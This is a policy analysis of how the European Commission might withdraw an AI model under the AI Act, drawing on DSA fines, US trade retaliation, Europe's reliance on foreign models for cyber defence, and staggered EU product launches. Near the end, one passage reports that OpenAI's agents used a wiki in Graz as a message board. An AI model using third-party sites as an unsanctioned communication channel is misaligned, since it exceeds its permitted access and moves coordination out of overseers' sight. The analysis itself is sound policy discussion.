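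DeepSeek was less cooperative, telling the Garante that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models and run them on their own servers without sending data to China. The AI Act suits this case better in one respect, because it regulates the model itself and not only the handling of personal data. But downloaded copies would be just as hard to retrieve under the Act.

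### Fines on X and Temu

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has so far relied mainly on fines and companies' promises to improve. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. X stayed online and challenged the fine in court.

Temu, the Chinese-owned shopping platform, received a €200 million fine in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. Fakti.bg reports that on 26 October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to remedy some of the violations. Temu has four months to carry out the plan, and an independent auditor must check the result. The Commission has since reached a preliminary view that Temu's controls on unsafe goods are still ineffective, which could lead to a second fine.

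These cases show that the Commission is willing to fine both American and Chinese companies, but they reveal less about whether it would remove a product. Neither fine took the service away from its users, so the Commission didn't have to defend a shutdown to European businesses. The Digital Services Act also covers different conduct, namely how platforms handle content, sellers and users, and its maximum fine of 6% of worldwide turnover is twice the AI Act's cap for models. The Temu plan does resemble one option under the AI Act, in which a developer offers safeguards and the Commission makes them binding.

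TikTok Lite is a closer precedent for a restriction. On 22 April 2024 the Commission threatened to suspend a programme in the app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos. TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later, before the Commission had ordered it to, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme from the EU binding. But the programme was new and TikTok could do without it, whereas European companies may have built their products around a leading AI model. The Commission was also acting under the Digital Services Act, which expressly allows interim measures, unlike the AI Act's articles on models.

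### What Europe would lose

Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptical members of the European Parliament have pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe. The American restrictions in June made Europe's dependence on them a practical problem. The Commission said the episode showed again why Europe needs technological sovereignty, and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

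The US lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Techzine reports. Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models concerned, became widely available again, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Europeans had seen another government cut off their access before their own regulator gained its powers. Semafor reports that the US secretary of state told diplomats to play down the idea that America holds a "kill switch" over AI. A European withdrawal would affect users similarly, but the EU would have chosen it and could decide when to end it.

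A withdrawal would be most awkward for Europe in cyber defence. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that by April 2026 Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities on its own, some in decades-old code. Defenders who find such flaws first can repair them before attackers use them. Anthropic gave the model, for defensive use only, to 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure.

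The EU spent months trying to get access to this kind of model rather than keep it out. According to IAPP, Regnier said in the spring that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office had its powers. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, and according to Techzine's source, neither did Britain's AI Security Institute.

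The Commission could write an order that exempts defenders, for example by stopping general sale but allowing ENISA and hospital security teams to keep their access. That would limit the damage if the developer agreed to keep serving them. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but not so that Europeans can use it to repair their networks. A developer in a dispute with the Commission might refuse to supply anyone in Europe.

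The dependence may decrease somewhat. The European Commission plans an EU evaluation capacity that covers cybersecurity and should be operational in 2027. Mistral, based in Paris, also gives some customers a European alternative. Neither would immediately replace the best American models, so the Commission will find it easier to withdraw a model that has close substitutes than one that is clearly ahead.

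### What the United States has done and threatened

The United States reacted strongly to the fine on X. Transport Topics reports that the US Trade Representative's office (USTR) accused the EU on 16 December 2025 of ignoring its objections. According to TechInformed, the office threatened "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and named nine firms, including SAP, Siemens, Spotify and Mistral. A week later the State Department imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

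Trump made a bigger threat over national taxes on digital services. In June 2026, one day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, he threatened a 100% tariff on any country with such a tax on American firms (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

On 24 July, the day after the Commission fined Google €890 million, Trump announced a trade investigation under Section 301, the American law against unfair foreign trade practices. He said the fines would be "entirely reversed" and that he expected a substantial tariff. *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* (Mason, Bloomberg) notes that a new investigation would take months and that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats against America's largest trading partners but retreated from others. He made a similar threat in September 2025, after the Commission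 fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, but the Commission still fined the company again ten months later.

The tariffs that USTR (2026) proposed on 25 November are based on a complaint about excess manufacturing capacity, not about the EU's technology rules. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* gives a headline rate of up to 15% for EU goods and an alternative of 20%, which USTR may impose if it finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

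A dispute over an American AI model could still make the higher tariff rate more likely. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so five extra percentage points would add roughly €27 billion a year in tariffs, before exemptions and lost trade. That is about 45 times the €600 million fine in the earlier example. European exporters of cars and machinery would bear much of the cost, and their governments would probably complain to the Commission long before OpenAI's case reached court.

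American officials have been less specific about the AI Act. Vance criticised European regulation in Paris, but the later threats mainly concerned fines, digital taxes and the rules for platforms. In August 2025 Trump also threatened to restrict exports of advanced chips to countries with such taxes and rules. He didn't name the AI Act, but the same threat would be effective in a dispute over a model because European AI companies depend on those chips.

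In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act's costs fall disproportionately on American firms and could help China catch up. The US government could use this argument in a trade case, though Nagrath doesn't call for tariffs. She asks Europe to simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with Washington.

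American politics may soften the response. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening for talks on global AI rules, although she expected the talks to take time. But the administration runs Section 301 cases, so a friendlier Congress would not necessarily prevent new tariffs.

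Because of these drawbacks, the Commission would probably request a narrow measure first. It might ask the developer to keep one new version off the market, or to suspend that version's agent functions until it had fixed them. Withdrawing a Chinese model would be less likely to provoke American retaliation, though it might provoke Chinese retaliation, and it would achieve less if the model's weights were public.

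### Whether developers would change the model or stay away

Supporters of EU regulation often expect companies to adopt European rules worldwide, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, switched the iPhone to the USB-C charging port worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU law that required the port from the end of 2024. Building two kinds of phone would have been expensive.

Software is easier to divide by region. When the Digital Markets Act obliged Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, Apple allowed them on iPhones in the EU but not in the United States. OpenAI did give all users a setting to keep their conversations out of training in April 2023, while ChatGPT was blocked in Italy. But Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting resulted from months of earlier work, not the Italian order.

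Several companies have also released AI products and other services later in the EU than elsewhere:

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta's Threads social network | July 2023 | December 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 |
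| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers |

Most of these companies launched in Europe after four to ten months, which suggests that they wanted the European market but were unwilling to delay launches elsewhere for it. Meta's decision is the most relevant to the AI Act because it concerned the model itself. The licence excluded individuals and companies based in the EU but let Europeans use finished products that contained the models. The table is only indirect evidence of how companies would respond to an order under the AI Act, because all these decisions came before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and companies mainly blamed data-protection or competition rules.

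A developer's response would depend on what the Commission asked for. The developer could add a stricter filter for European customers without changing anything elsewhere. If the Commission asked for retraining, the cost of maintaining two versions would give the developer a stronger reason to release the safer one everywhere, but also a stronger reason to keep the model out of Europe for a while. Developers are therefore most likely to adopt an EU safeguard worldwide (the Brussels effect) when it costs little or other governments also want it.

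### What would continue outside Europe

An EU order stops supply to the EU market. The developer could keep selling the model in the United States, and could use it to write its own software and help train the next model. Even if the finding had come from the UK, British customers would still have the model unless the British government or the developer acted.

A model withdrawn from the EU market could also still cause harm there. A hacker in Brazil with an American account could use it against a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's security team could no longer use it to look for weaknesses. Agents can also reach European websites without having European customers. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. An order to stop sales in Austria would not have prevented this.

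Withdrawing a model would protect Europeans best from dangers that arise when they use it themselves. If a model gave hospitals confident but dangerous medical advice, withdrawing it would remove most of the risk to European patients. Withdrawal would protect Europeans much less from a model that is dangerous mainly because it can attack computers from anywhere, and the most alarming foreign findings of 2026 concerned that ability.
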